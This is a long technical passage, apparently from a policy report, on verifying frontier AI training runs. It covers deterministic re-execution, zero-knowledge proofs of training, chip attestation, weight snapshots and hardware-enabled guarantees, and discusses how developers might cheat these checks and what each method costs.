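*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* calls bit-exact reproduction of large models a "tractable engineering problem", and *DASH* reports that deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry. Developers want it for debugging, because a bug is much easier to find when an engineer can replay the failed step exactly.

The main objection is that exact replay depends on every kernel, library and setting in the training system, and engineers change these often. A routine update can alter the order of additions, and therefore the result. A server failure can do the same if the remaining machines divide up the work differently. Ordinary data loaders may also deliver examples in a different order when the number of machines changes.

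OPEN-1B shows that a developer can solve some of these problems in advance. Its training data form one fixed sequence that depends only on the seed and the list of files, so adding or removing machines doesn't affect the order. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, each restarted from a saved checkpoint. After each restart, the team repeated some steps and confirmed that the hashes matched the earlier ones. But the run used 48 chips, and frontier clusters may have thousands of times as many.

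A developer could update its software during the run if it logged each change and the step at which it took effect. The verifier could then restore the right version for each sampled segment. This would require an archive of every library, compiler and custom kernel, along with working chips of each type or an accurate emulator. The developer may also regard its kernels as trade secrets. If an engineer forgot to log an update, an honest developer could fail the check.

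So the objection is mainly about cost and discipline, and a regulator would have to impose the record-keeping rules before training begins. Reinforcement learning needs further work because the text the model generates must also repeat exactly. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses part of this problem by making the programs that generate text and those that train on it produce bit-for-bit identical results.

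### Hardware faults that look like cheating

Chips occasionally miscalculate without reporting an error. A comparison that allows small differences might miss a minor fault, but under exact comparison one wrong bit makes the segment fail the check, just as tampering would. In Verde, an honest provider with a faulty chip would lose the dispute, because the referee determines only whose output is wrong, not why.

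If the results don't match, a verifier should first repeat the segment on a second machine, in case its own hardware is at fault. It can then search for the first operation that differs, as Verde's referee does. A random fault would probably affect one operation on one chip, and every later result would be computed correctly from the wrong value. An undeclared term in the loss would affect every chip at every step that used it. The verifier can also continue from the developer's next checkpoint, so one fault doesn't invalidate the rest of the record.

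A careful cheater could still disguise a small, deliberate change to the weights as a fault. The regulator might set a maximum fault rate in advance, but that would bring back some of the tolerance that exact comparison was meant to remove. Alternatively, the regulator could require developers to recheck some of their training steps as they go and redo any that fail before committing to the hashes. This would catch many accidental faults and make it harder to blame the remaining mismatches on them.

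### Where re-execution would take place

Baker and colleagues call this approach "partial workload re-execution with constraints" and combine it with sensors that measure, for example, a data centre's power use. Chips in a physically secure location would check that declared work can be reproduced, and the sensors would help show whether any computing went undeclared. The plan probably needs separate trusted clusters, small enough for both sides to secure physically, and nobody has yet built such clusters for this purpose. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* similarly proposes re-running random samples of recorded network traffic in facilities cut off from outside networks.

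Even an exact match wouldn't expose the disguised update described earlier, which copies in weights hidden in a data file, so the verifier would also need to check the code and data.

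## Can a developer prove what it ran without revealing it?

To re-run part of a training run, a verifier or a trusted cluster has to load the developer's code, data and weights. The developer could keep all of these private by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. Researchers have produced such proofs for single fine-tuning steps on models with up to 13 billion weights, but nobody has yet proved a frontier pre-training run. If a rule restricts which designs are permitted and the architecture stays secret, the verifier also needs proof that the architecture complies.

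### The statement to be proved

For a training run, the statement to be proved is that the committed program, run on the committed data, produced the committed weights. The prover holds the files and every intermediate result, while the verifier holds only the files' hashes.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the three properties such a proof needs: an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted, and the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

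The prover first turns the program into constraints, which are equations that hold only if every operation was correct. Take a model with a single weight w that predicts w·x, with a loss of ½(wx − y)² and a learning rate of 1. If w = 3, x = 2 and y = 4, one training step gives four constraints:

```
a  = w · x      3 · 2 = 6
e  = a − y      6 − 4 = 2
g  = e · x      2 · 2 = 4
w' = w − g      3 − 4 = −1
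```

The verifier has hashes of the old weight, the data and the new weight. The proof shows that the prover knows numbers that match these hashes and satisfy all four equations, without revealing the numbers.

A training step of a large model involves trillions of such equations. Proof systems avoid checking them one at a time by testing many together at random points. Suppose the prover claims that C is the product of the matrices A and B:

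```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (2, 3), and compares A(Br) with Cr. Both equal (104, 236). If the prover had changed the 50 to 51, Cr would be (104, 239) and the test would fail. This test, called Freivalds' algorithm, takes about 3n² multiplications for n × n matrices, while recomputing the product takes n³. With n = 16,384, the width of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the test needs about 5,500 times fewer multiplications. Most proof systems for large models use a related method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a very large sum to a short series of random challenges.

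### Why training is expensive to prove

These random tests need exact arithmetic. In floating point, A(Br) and Cr round at different steps, so even an honestly computed result would often fail. Proof systems therefore work in a finite field, usually the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with totals wrapping around. If p is 97, the new weight of −1 in the example becomes 96. Sums are then exact in any order, but the prover has to scale fractions up to whole numbers first.

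AI chips are poorly suited to this work. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that the numbers in a proof are 31 to 256 bits wide, while AI chips get most of their speed from units that multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model takes about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, and fits on a single chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

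The backward pass gives the prover more to prove, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two more, one for the gradient of the layer's input and one for the gradient of its weights. Functions such as softmax have derivatives that don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications, so the prover typically shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) notes that the optimiser's state and the random sampling of data also add constraints.

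Scaling to whole numbers also means that the proof covers an approximation of the training step, not the floating-point version the chips ran. This mismatch matters more for verification than the overhead does. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that it is acceptable when a company proves a single answer from a finished model, but not when it has to prove that particular chips performed a particular series of operations. Over a long run, the approximation would also drift away from the real weights. A developer could avoid the mismatch by training in whole numbers from the start, but Xia and colleagues list number formats that suit both training and proofs as an open problem, partly because the effect on accuracy is uncertain.

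### From small networks to fine-tuning

*zkDL* (2023) presented what it called the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. Proving one update of an eight-layer network with 10 million weights, using a batch of 64 examples, took less than a second. Each proof covers the arithmetic of an update, and the method can combine proofs for different layers and steps.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system in which the proof for each training iteration also confirms that the previous iteration's proof was valid. The latest proof therefore shows that the prover has trained the committed model correctly on the committed data from the beginning. The proof is 1.36 megabytes and a verifier can check it in about a tenth of a second, however long the run.

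Producing the proof is much slower. An early version took 22 minutes per training step on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a later figure of about 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per step, proving 78,000 steps, the length of the runs in the original proof-of-learning experiments, would take more than two years.

Liao and colleagues moved to much larger models by proving less of the training. Their system, now called VeriLoRA, covers low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. Proving a single step, including the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, takes about 250 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip for a model with 13 billion weights. The proof shows that the prover computed one change to the small matrices correctly, but not how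 the frozen weights were produced. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* joins the proofs of individual steps into one certificate, which ties the finished model to a public starting model, a declared program and a committed dataset. Xia and colleagues list it as taking 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four chips.

Xia and colleagues also ran several of these systems to find which parts take the most time. For a model with 7 billion weights, VeriLoRA took 38 seconds to prove a training step on 64 tokens, 5,000 times as long as the step itself, and 253 seconds to prove one on 2,048 tokens, 11,100 times as long. If proving pre-training took only 5,000 times as long as the training, proving a three-month run on the same chips would take 1,250 years.

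No single operation took up most of the proving time in every system. In VeriLoRA, proving that the frozen weights matched their commitment took about 11.5 seconds whatever the length of the text, while doing the same for intermediate values rose from 6 to 55 seconds as the text got longer. Memory was a hard limit, since proving a step of the 13-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens needed more than the 40 gigabytes of a smaller A100, though it finished in 327 seconds on the 80-gigabyte version. With LoRA, the prover can also commit to the main weights once and reuse the commitment because they never change, an advantage that would be lost in pre-training, which changes all of them at every step.

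### A design for frontier pre-training

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to avoid these drawbacks. The prover commits to intermediate results during ordinary floating-point training, and later proves only a random sample of them. The method is meant for dense pre-training, in which the model uses all its weights for every token.

Before training, the developer writes a specification of one complete training step. It is a structured file that lists every operation in the forward pass, backward pass and optimiser, with the size of each array, the number formats, the order of additions, the random seeds and the rule for choosing batches. The developer keeps this file private and publishes one hash:

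```
H( H(specification), root(dataset), root(starting weights) )
```

At every step of the run, the chips compute Merkle tree roots for six arrays per layer and add them to a public chain of hashes. A separate device hashes the traffic between servers, which ties the chain to data the servers actually exchanged.

When the verifier challenges a step, the developer reloads the stored weights, repeats the step on its own chips and passes the intermediate values to a public checking program. This program runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that produces a proof that a program ran correctly. The checking program confirms that the supplied values match the published roots, then recomputes only a sample of them from their inputs. To reproduce the chips' rounding exactly, it splits each floating-point number into sign, exponent and digits and writes constraints for those parts,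 an estimated 90 for each multiplication and addition.

With 4,605 sampled entries per matrix, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the entries is about 10^−20. For Llama 3.1 405B, sampling cuts the number of constraints per training step from roughly 5.5 × 10^18 to 2.6 × 10^13.

The developer produces three kinds of proof, the first at the start of the run. After the developer publishes its commitment, the verifier picks random positions in the dataset. The developer trains for one step on the documents at those positions and proves that the documents belong to the committed dataset, that the step followed the specification, and that the resulting weights are the first link in the chain. This proof is needed because the commitment alone is only a signed statement of what the developer intends to do.

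The second kind covers sampled steps from the rest of the run. The verifier commits to a random seed before training and reveals it only after the chain is complete, so the developer can't limit its violations to steps that won't be checked. The proof for a sampled step also confirms that each layer's output is the next layer's input, and that the new weights follow from the old ones and the gradient. The developer must be able to produce the data for any sampled step. Storing the weights of Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 gigabytes per step, so a developer might keep only the latest 100 steps. It would then need to replay older steps exactly from saved checkpoints, or face challenges on them before it deletes them.

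The third kind concerns running claims, which the developer makes before training and the proof of every step then tests. For a compute limit, each proof adds the current step's operations to a total and confirms that the total is still below the limit. A claim can also concern the procedure, such as "no reinforcement learning phase", or the data, such as a maximum share of documents that a public classifier flags. For clause C of the example rule, a developer could claim that every step uses next-token loss, and the checker would look up the loss in the hidden specification.

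Such a claim covers only the steps between the starting weights and the final committed weights. A developer could copy the final weights, apply reinforcement learning to the copy, and still have a valid proof for the original run. The verifier would therefore have to confirm that the model in use has the final committed weights.

### What the sampled proofs would cost and catch

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run like that of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of this would come from making the training deterministic. They contrast it with an estimate in Baker and colleagues' report that zero-knowledge proofs would have an overhead of about 500,000 times the training itself.

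The saving depends on proving very little. One possible set of challenges for a run of 100,000 steps would cost about $326,000:

| Part of a step to be proved | Time on 1,024 chips | Cost of each proof | Number of proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 |
| Six layers in a row | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 |
| Whole step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 |

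Proving all 100,000 steps in full would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget, so a developer would have to prove only a sample, with the limits described earlier. A sample of 1,000 steps would almost certainly include a bad step if 1% of all steps broke the specification, but would have only a 1% chance of including one if just a single step did.

Checks on single operations can miss a bad step even when the verifier samples that step. Suppose a developer secretly adds a term to the loss. The backward pass then starts from the wrong gradient, but every later multiplication can still be correct for its inputs, so the violation might show up only where the loss is calculated. A step of Llama 3.1 405B has about 2,600 matrix multiplications. If the 10,000 challenges that need the least compute were spread evenly over these and the loss, only about four would check the loss. The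 ten challenges that cover a whole step would also check it, making 14 in total. A forbidden term in 1% of the steps would then escape all 14 checks about 87% of the time. A verifier interested in clause C should therefore direct many of its challenges at the loss, which the protocol allows.

All these costs are design estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have measured the slowdown from determinism, but they haven't built the proof system. The figure of 90 constraints could be between 50 and 150, and the assumed proving speed may be optimistic. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away (mid-2029), while custom chips for verification would take six to ten years. The 36-month estimate depends on progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass of a transformer in native floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has done even for a model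 with a million weights. If a fundamental obstacle blocks this, they would have to redesign the protocol. They first called their paper *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, but Xia and colleagues cite it under a more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*.

The design also leaves out several common features of frontier training:

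- **Mixtures of experts.** The router picks experts during the run, so the developer would have to commit to those choices too and prove that the router made them.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The proof would also have to cover how the model generated its training text and how the developer calculated the reward.
- **Several data centres.** Different parties may control the links between sites, and the design assumes that the verifier can observe all of them.
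- **Traffic inside a server.** Chips in the same server exchange partial results over internal links that the network device can't observe.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to add these features without starting again. Until they do, the design would not cover DeepSeek-V4, because it is a mixture of experts, and no developer could use the design to prove compliance with clause D. They recommend beginning with reinforcement learning that uses automatic rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests, because the specification can then state the reward rule in full. If the reward comes from another model, that model needs its own proof of training.

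### Proving that a hidden design obeys the rule

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that earlier proofs of training conceal the data and the weights but not the training process, because the public program that checks the proof contains it. A regulator could read that program and decide whether the rule permits the design. With Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' private specification, the regulator would see only a hash of the specification and a proof that the developer followed it, and could not tell from these whether the hidden design was a permitted transformer or a forbidden one.

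The checker excludes some designs by rejecting any operation outside a fixed list, which includes matrix multiplication, attention, activation functions and norms. But a developer can build a forbidden design from permitted operations, so the rule can't just be a list of operations.

The developer would need to supply a second proof, about the specification itself. ZkAudit is a precedent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes it as a two-stage system. In the first stage, the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that they belong to the same training run. In the second, auditors can ask for the result of any function of the data and weights. Here, the function would take the specification and return "permitted" or "not permitted".

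For clause B, such a function could use the revised wording suggested earlier, under which no chain of more than 20,000 operations may run without passing through readable text. The developer would commit to a specification that also describes how the model generates text, since the existing format covers only training. A public checker would then:

1. hash the hidden specification and compare the result with the commitment;
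2. confirm that only tokens and cache entries pass from one token's calculation to the next;
3. confirm that each layer reads only cache entries written by the same layer, counting every pass of a loop as a separate layer;
4. calculate the depth of every operation and confirm that none exceeds 20,000.

The depth calculation follows the arrows in the graph:

```
depth(v) = 0                                    if v is a readable token
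depth(v) = cost(v) + largest depth(u)           otherwise, over all inputs u of v
```

The depth assigned to each type of operation would come from a public table. The 60-layer transformer in the earlier example has a depth of 5,340, so its developer could produce a proof. With four steps of latent reasoning between readable tokens, the depth would be 21,360, and the developer couldn't produce one. The verifier would learn only whether the design passed. The proof should also take little compute, because the specification lists thousands of operations, while proving one training step takes 2.6 × 10^13 constraints.

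The hardest part is again checking readability. The checker can test formal conditions, such as the ban on gradients flowing back through a readable point, but it can't test whether the tokens mean what they appear to mean. The verifier would also need evidence that the public service follows the committed specification.

Secrecy also makes mistakes in the rule more damaging. An inspector who reads a developer's code might notice that two cache operations together create a hidden loop, even if the people who wrote the rule never thought of that trick. A checker tests only the conditions written into it. If the regulator finds the loophole later, it can't inspect earlier designs to see who used it, although it could require developers to prove that their old commitments satisfy the corrected rule. A regulator might therefore prefer to read the specification and use zero-knowledge proofs only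 to protect the weights and data.

The same approach would work less well for clause E, because a dataset doesn't show who or what wrote its documents. The developer could prove that a public classifier flags only a small share of them as machine-written, but the classifier would make mistakes and couldn't reliably distinguish text written by a declared model from text written by an undeclared one.

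### Proving results instead of training

Some systems called "proof of training" avoid the computation needed to prove the backward pass by proving a property of the finished model instead. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to prove that a model is close to the best possible solution of its training problem, so the amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of training steps. The verifier would accept this proof however the developer reached that solution.

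zkLLMPoT, published by Liang and colleagues in October 2026, does something similar for language models. The developer declares its architecture publicly and commits to its weights. The auditor, who has already chosen a measure such as next-token loss, then selects the test texts. The developer runs the committed model on them and proves the score. Because the weights are fixed before the auditor reveals the texts, the developer can't tune the model to them.

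Proving the operations that the prototype covers took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and a 512-token text, and checking the proof took less than half a second. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, proving took 41 to 59 seconds. These times don't depend on how long the developer trained the model, because the proof leaves out the backward pass and the optimiser.

A good score would support a declaration under clause A, since weights trained for a different architecture would probably score badly when run in the declared one. But the proof contains no information about how the developer trained the model, so it can't settle clauses C, D or E.

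A provider can mislead even when it uses the architecture it declared. Xia and colleagues describe an attack called Hollow-LLM in which a provider keeps the promised architecture and number of weights but chooses weight values that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model. The provider could still produce a valid proof that it ran the model correctly.

### Errors in the proof system

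A zero-knowledge proof guarantees only what its constraints express. In the one-weight example, if a programmer left out the constraint that ties w to the hash of the old weight, a cheating prover could start from any weight. Honest proofs would still pass, so ordinary use wouldn't reveal the error.

Xia and colleagues found an error of this kind in a reworked public version of zkLLM, a system for proving that a language model's answers were computed correctly. The reworked version rejected shortened inputs, corrupted intermediate values and shortened weight files, but it still accepted the proof when they changed the values of the weights, because the code didn't tie those values to the claim.

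Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design would use the same public checker for every model, so outside experts could concentrate on that checker, the constraints for each operation, and the virtual machine underneath. A flaw in any of these would affect every developer's proofs, and a state that discovered one would have a strong reason to keep it secret. A mistake in the converter that turns a developer's training code into a specification would be less dangerous, because the specification wouldn't match the training and an honest developer's proof would fail.

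A verifier can look for missing constraints by submitting deliberately false claims, with one weight, one document or one term of the loss changed, and checking that the system rejects each one. It can also compare proofs with the results of another method. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes re-running samples in isolated facilities its tentative plan A and zero-knowledge proofs its plan B, for use if they mature. A regime with both could re-run a few steps that the developer had already proved, and any disagreement would point to a fault in one of the two systems.

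## Can the chips attest what they ran?

Zero-knowledge proofs don't require the verifier to trust the prover, but they take a lot of computing. Alternatively, the chips can record their own activity and sign the record. In remote attestation, a chip sends a distant verifier a signed statement about the software it is running. Hashing and signing take little computing, so the record could cover every training step, whereas re-execution and sampled proofs cover only some. However, the verifier has to trust the hardware, which is usually in the prover's building.

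### From a factory key to a signed report

The manufacturer gives each chip a private key that ordinary software can't read. The manufacturer also certifies a matching public key, which lets anyone check the chip's signatures but not forge them.

When the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, and each hash includes the one before. This procedure is known as measured boot. In simplified form:

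```
m1 = H(firmware)
m2 = H(m1, operating system)
m3 = H(m2, training program)
report = Sign(private key; m3, nonce)
```

Firmware is the low-level software that controls a chip. The verifier supplies a nonce, a fresh random number, so the prover can't pass off an old report as new. Changing one character in any software layer changes the measurement m3. The verifier checks the signature, then compares m3 with the value it calculated for the software it expects.

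Two other features support the report. Secure boot makes a chip refuse firmware that lacks an approved signature. A trusted execution environment protects the program while it runs, so the machine's owner can't alter it after the measurement. Chip companies sell this protection as Confidential Computing.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are extending such reports into training records. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the processors sign a temporary key and a record of the software loaded at the start. The temporary key then signs all the code and data the machine loads for training. An auditor who receives the files can check that they match the signatures.

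A valid report shows which code the machine loaded, but the verifier has to check separately whether that code implements a permitted design. A script that breaches clause D by rewarding the reasoning text still gets a valid signature. Like a training transcript, a signed record wouldn't reveal an honest mistake or who wrote the training data.

The verifier could read the code or approve its hash in advance. To keep the code secret, the developer could instead run a public checker inside the trusted execution environment, and the environment would sign only the checker's verdict. For clause B, the checker could calculate opaque serial depth, like the calculator described earlier. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, expect similar hardware to let developers prove that they trained a model with specific architectural or data safeguards.

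### Snapshots of the weights in memory

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a scheme that requires less of the chip. At random times, the firmware briefly freezes the chip, copies the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory and hashes the copy. It then either stores the hash on the chip or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. Because the timing is random, the prover can't swap in innocent weights just before a copy is made.

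Inspectors later pick chips at random from a register of those the developer holds. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. The developer must match every hash to the transcript of a declared run. It needs transcripts for its small runs too, because one chip's share of the weights doesn't reveal how large the whole run was.

If a chip saves f snapshots a day on average and works on a run for T days, the chance that it saves at least one is 1 − e^(−fT). Suppose the run uses a fraction q of the prover's chips and the inspectors examine s of them. Then:

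```
chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × (1 − e^(−fT)))^s
```

Take a prover with 100,000 chips that uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run lasting 30 days:

| Average time between snapshots | Chips in the run that hold a snapshot | Inspections needed for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Practically all | 22 |
| 10 days | 95% | 24 |
| 30 days | 63% | 36 |
| 100 days | 26% | 88 |
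| 1 year | 8% | 291 |

Shavit's assumed rate of one snapshot every ten days is therefore frequent enough for a run of this size. More frequent snapshots would save few inspections, and each snapshot can delay all the other chips in the run. The prover also gains little by changing the number of chips, because using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, and using more chips for a shorter time raises it.

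Small violations are much harder to catch. If the forbidden part is a final three-day phase of reinforcement learning on 1,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 890 chips for the same 90% chance of catching it. Their odds could improve if the chips that later serve the model to users also saved snapshots, because those chips would hold the final weights.

Shavit also estimates that in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an Nvidia H100, a verifier would need about 232,000 inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching any training run of roughly 10^25 operations within 30 days. The first stage of DeepSeek-V4's training took about that many operations. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the work would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The number of inspections needed grows in proportion to the number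 of chips in the world.

Two problems remain on the chip itself. The firmware has to find the weights, which different training programs store in different places. It also has no simple way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until someone solves this, Shavit would exempt some chips from the scheme, and the scheme's guarantee would cover only the monitored chips. Verifiers also need a reliable way to match the snapshots to transcripts, and the methods for checking transcripts still have the weaknesses described earlier.

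### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues propose a fuller record, in which the chips sign a certificate for every job:

1. The prover loads a job and declares whether it is training or inference. It also declares which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data.
2. The system software, meaning the firmware and operating system, tests this declaration against the code and against what happens while the job runs.
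3. The software checks that the model, code and data satisfy the rule, or logs them so that the verifier can check later in a protected environment.
4. The chips sign the result.

The second step is necessary because a prover could label harmless numbers as the weights and hide the real weights in an output that looks like something else. The software can look for patterns that reveal this. In training, for example, the chips repeatedly combine their results to update the weights, and the weights are the main thing that leaves the cluster at the end. Baker and colleagues list this step as unsolved when the prover deliberately obscures its code.

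Certificates could be especially useful for clause D. Checks on a sample of training steps can easily miss a few forbidden rewards, but a complete log would contain every reward calculation done on the monitored machines. A checker could then look for any that used the reasoning text.

A prover might also delete an incriminating certificate. To guard against this, each chip could keep a count of its certificates in storage that only the system software can change. The certificates could also record how much computing each job used, so that a missing one would leave some of the chip's hours unexplained. A stricter version would limit what a chip can do until the verifier confirms receiving the latest certificates.

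The prover could also build a cluster that mixes unmodified chips with doctored ones that log nothing. Each unmodified chip would therefore have to check another chip's certificate before exchanging data with it, and keep checking that the connection hasn't changed.

A limited version of workload certificates already exists as open-source software. The UK's AI Security Institute has used similar hardware features in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but the pilot ran confidential safety evaluations rather than certifying training.

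### A separate processor beside the accelerator

In both of these schemes, the chip being checked also produces the evidence. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, use a separate device to produce it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all data and instructions passing between them. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor. The processor checks locally whether the rule was followed and can release only a signed verdict, so the developer's code and weights stay inside the enclosure.

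A small processor is easier to secure than a large accelerator, and its designers can publish the design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. It doesn't have to repeat all of the accelerator's work. Petrie and Aarne suggest a guarantee processor fast enough to double-check one of the 192 main processing units in Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

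What the processor can establish about a design depends on where it sits. One promising place is the network card, which carries data between servers and which operators can already replace with another company's card. The network card can also read the accelerator's memory, and Petrie and Aarne say that direct access to memory would help to verify claims about a model's architecture. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests storing computation graphs in protected memory as a record of the kind of computing a chip has done. For clause B, such a graph could show whether a hidden state from the last layer returns to the first layer at the next token.

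*Guaranteeable Memory* (Petrie, 2025) proposes moving the monitor inside the accelerator's package. An open-source "guarantee chiplet" would sit underneath the stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold the weights and gradients, and monitor traffic in and out of them. It could certify snapshots of the memory, the instructions sent to the chip, or random checks on computations and data transfers. This would allow snapshots like Shavit's without relying on the accelerator's firmware. All leading accelerators use this kind of memory, so one design could suit several manufacturers.

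How strong the enclosure must be depends on the promise it protects. For claims about past training, inspectors only need to be able to tell whether someone has opened many of the devices. For promises about future training, the enclosure must also permanently disable the chip when it detects tampering, because a state could otherwise break the seals openly and keep using the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the technology has its most distinctive advantages in agreements between states.

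### What exists and what needs new silicon

Chip designers including Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described Nvidia's version as an early release that covered only a single server. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its Vera Rubin system would extend Confidential Computing to a whole rack of 72 accelerators. A frontier run may use thousands of such racks, and the verifier would need a consistent record from all of them.

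Current chips also count their own operations, memory accesses and power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that Nvidia built the H100's counters for debugging and that firmware can access them, which makes them weak evidence against a determined cheater. The counters also measure how much work a chip did, not which loss function it used.

Purpose-built meters have to be built into new chips. One proposal would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip to limit how much computing it can do without a licence. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Ansari classes on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still need research and lack working prototypes. Nobody has yet published how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through a second device, as guarantee processors require.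 The one FlexHEG prototype measures power from outside the chip and doesn't read memory.

| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Design and test a secure processor to retrofit to existing chips (Scher and Thiergart) | Less than 2 years |
| Build guarantee hardware into new accelerators and wait for these to replace older ones at the frontier (Petrie and Aarne) | 3.7–7.9 years |
| Develop on-chip metering, then deploy it widely (cited by Ansari) | 1.5–4 years, then another 4 |
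| Make custom chips for verification (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 6–10 years |

The first estimate is much shorter because Scher and Thiergart consider adding a device to chips data centres already own. Integrated hardware takes 1 to 4 years to design and then 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the previous generation. Harack and colleagues think states could verify AI work in data centres within a few years of serious effort, using narrow-purpose verification hardware and a jointly verified data centre.

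Governments have so far mostly supported simpler features. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the flexHEG reports. In the United States, the administration's AI plan calls for exploring ways to verify the location of AI chips, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and the proposed Chip Security Act mainly aims to stop chips from being diverted abroad. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the draft act covers only data-centre chips and prohibits features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable chips without due process. Verifying a chip's location may help against smuggling, but it doesn't show which architecture or training method the chip is running.

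### The security record

Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections that attestation relies on. In 2020, a team led by a graduate student defeated a certified Intel security module. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's Confidential Computing and related technologies. Phone security has become much harder to bypass since the early 2010s. But manufacturers usually can't fix a flaw in the silicon after selling the chip, and replacing an insecure generation could mean replacing millions of accelerators.

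Attestations are even less reliable when an attacker has physical access to the hardware. TEE.fail, an attack published by academic researchers in October 2025, extracted secret keys from protected environments on up-to-date Intel and AMD server processors, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. The researchers also showed that such keys could undermine Nvidia's Confidential Computing, which relies on the server's main processor. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

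That may be a reasonable limit for a bank that rents computers from a cloud company, since the cloud company has little reason to attack its own machines. Under a treaty, the prover owns the building and has the strongest motive to cheat. With a stolen signing key, it could issue correctly signed reports for training that never happened. Covering every step would then no longer be an advantage, because every step of the record could be false.

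Petrie and Aarne think today's trusted execution environments may be adequate for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break them. Between states, the environments could serve as a stopgap, supported by tamper-evident seals, other sensors and intelligence agencies watching for attempts at evasion. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for checking finished models in use and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

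Better enclosures are possible. IBM and Private Machines sell four security devices with the highest rating under the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, though an older IBM device has been broken. AI accelerators are harder to seal because they give off far more heat. Start-ups are working on the problem, according to the forum post *can hardware save us from software*. One of them, Tamper Sec, is developing protection that operators could add to existing servers.

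Ansari argues that since no chip can resist every attack, the standard should be that tampering leaves evidence, as in nuclear inspections. A state might be able to break into one machine unnoticed, but doing so to thousands under random inspection would be much harder. This argument is strongest if each chip has its own key and a key from one machine is useless on the others.

### Keys held by a foreign vendor

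Suppose China wanted to check an American developer that trains on Nvidia chips. The chips' reports would depend on keys that Nvidia, an American company, put into the hardware and on firmware that it signed. If Nvidia had kept copies of the keys, or signed special firmware at its government's request, the developer could produce false reports that looked genuine. The United States would have the same worry about a Chinese developer using Huawei's chips. The prover may also be suspicious, because a foreign-made monitor could contain a hidden way to spy on its work or switch off its chips.

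Baker and colleagues suggest transferring the authority to approve firmware from the vendor to a party the verifier chooses. The two sides could also compute the expected hashes together by simulating a compliant start-up in a protected environment, so that neither has to accept the vendor's hashes.

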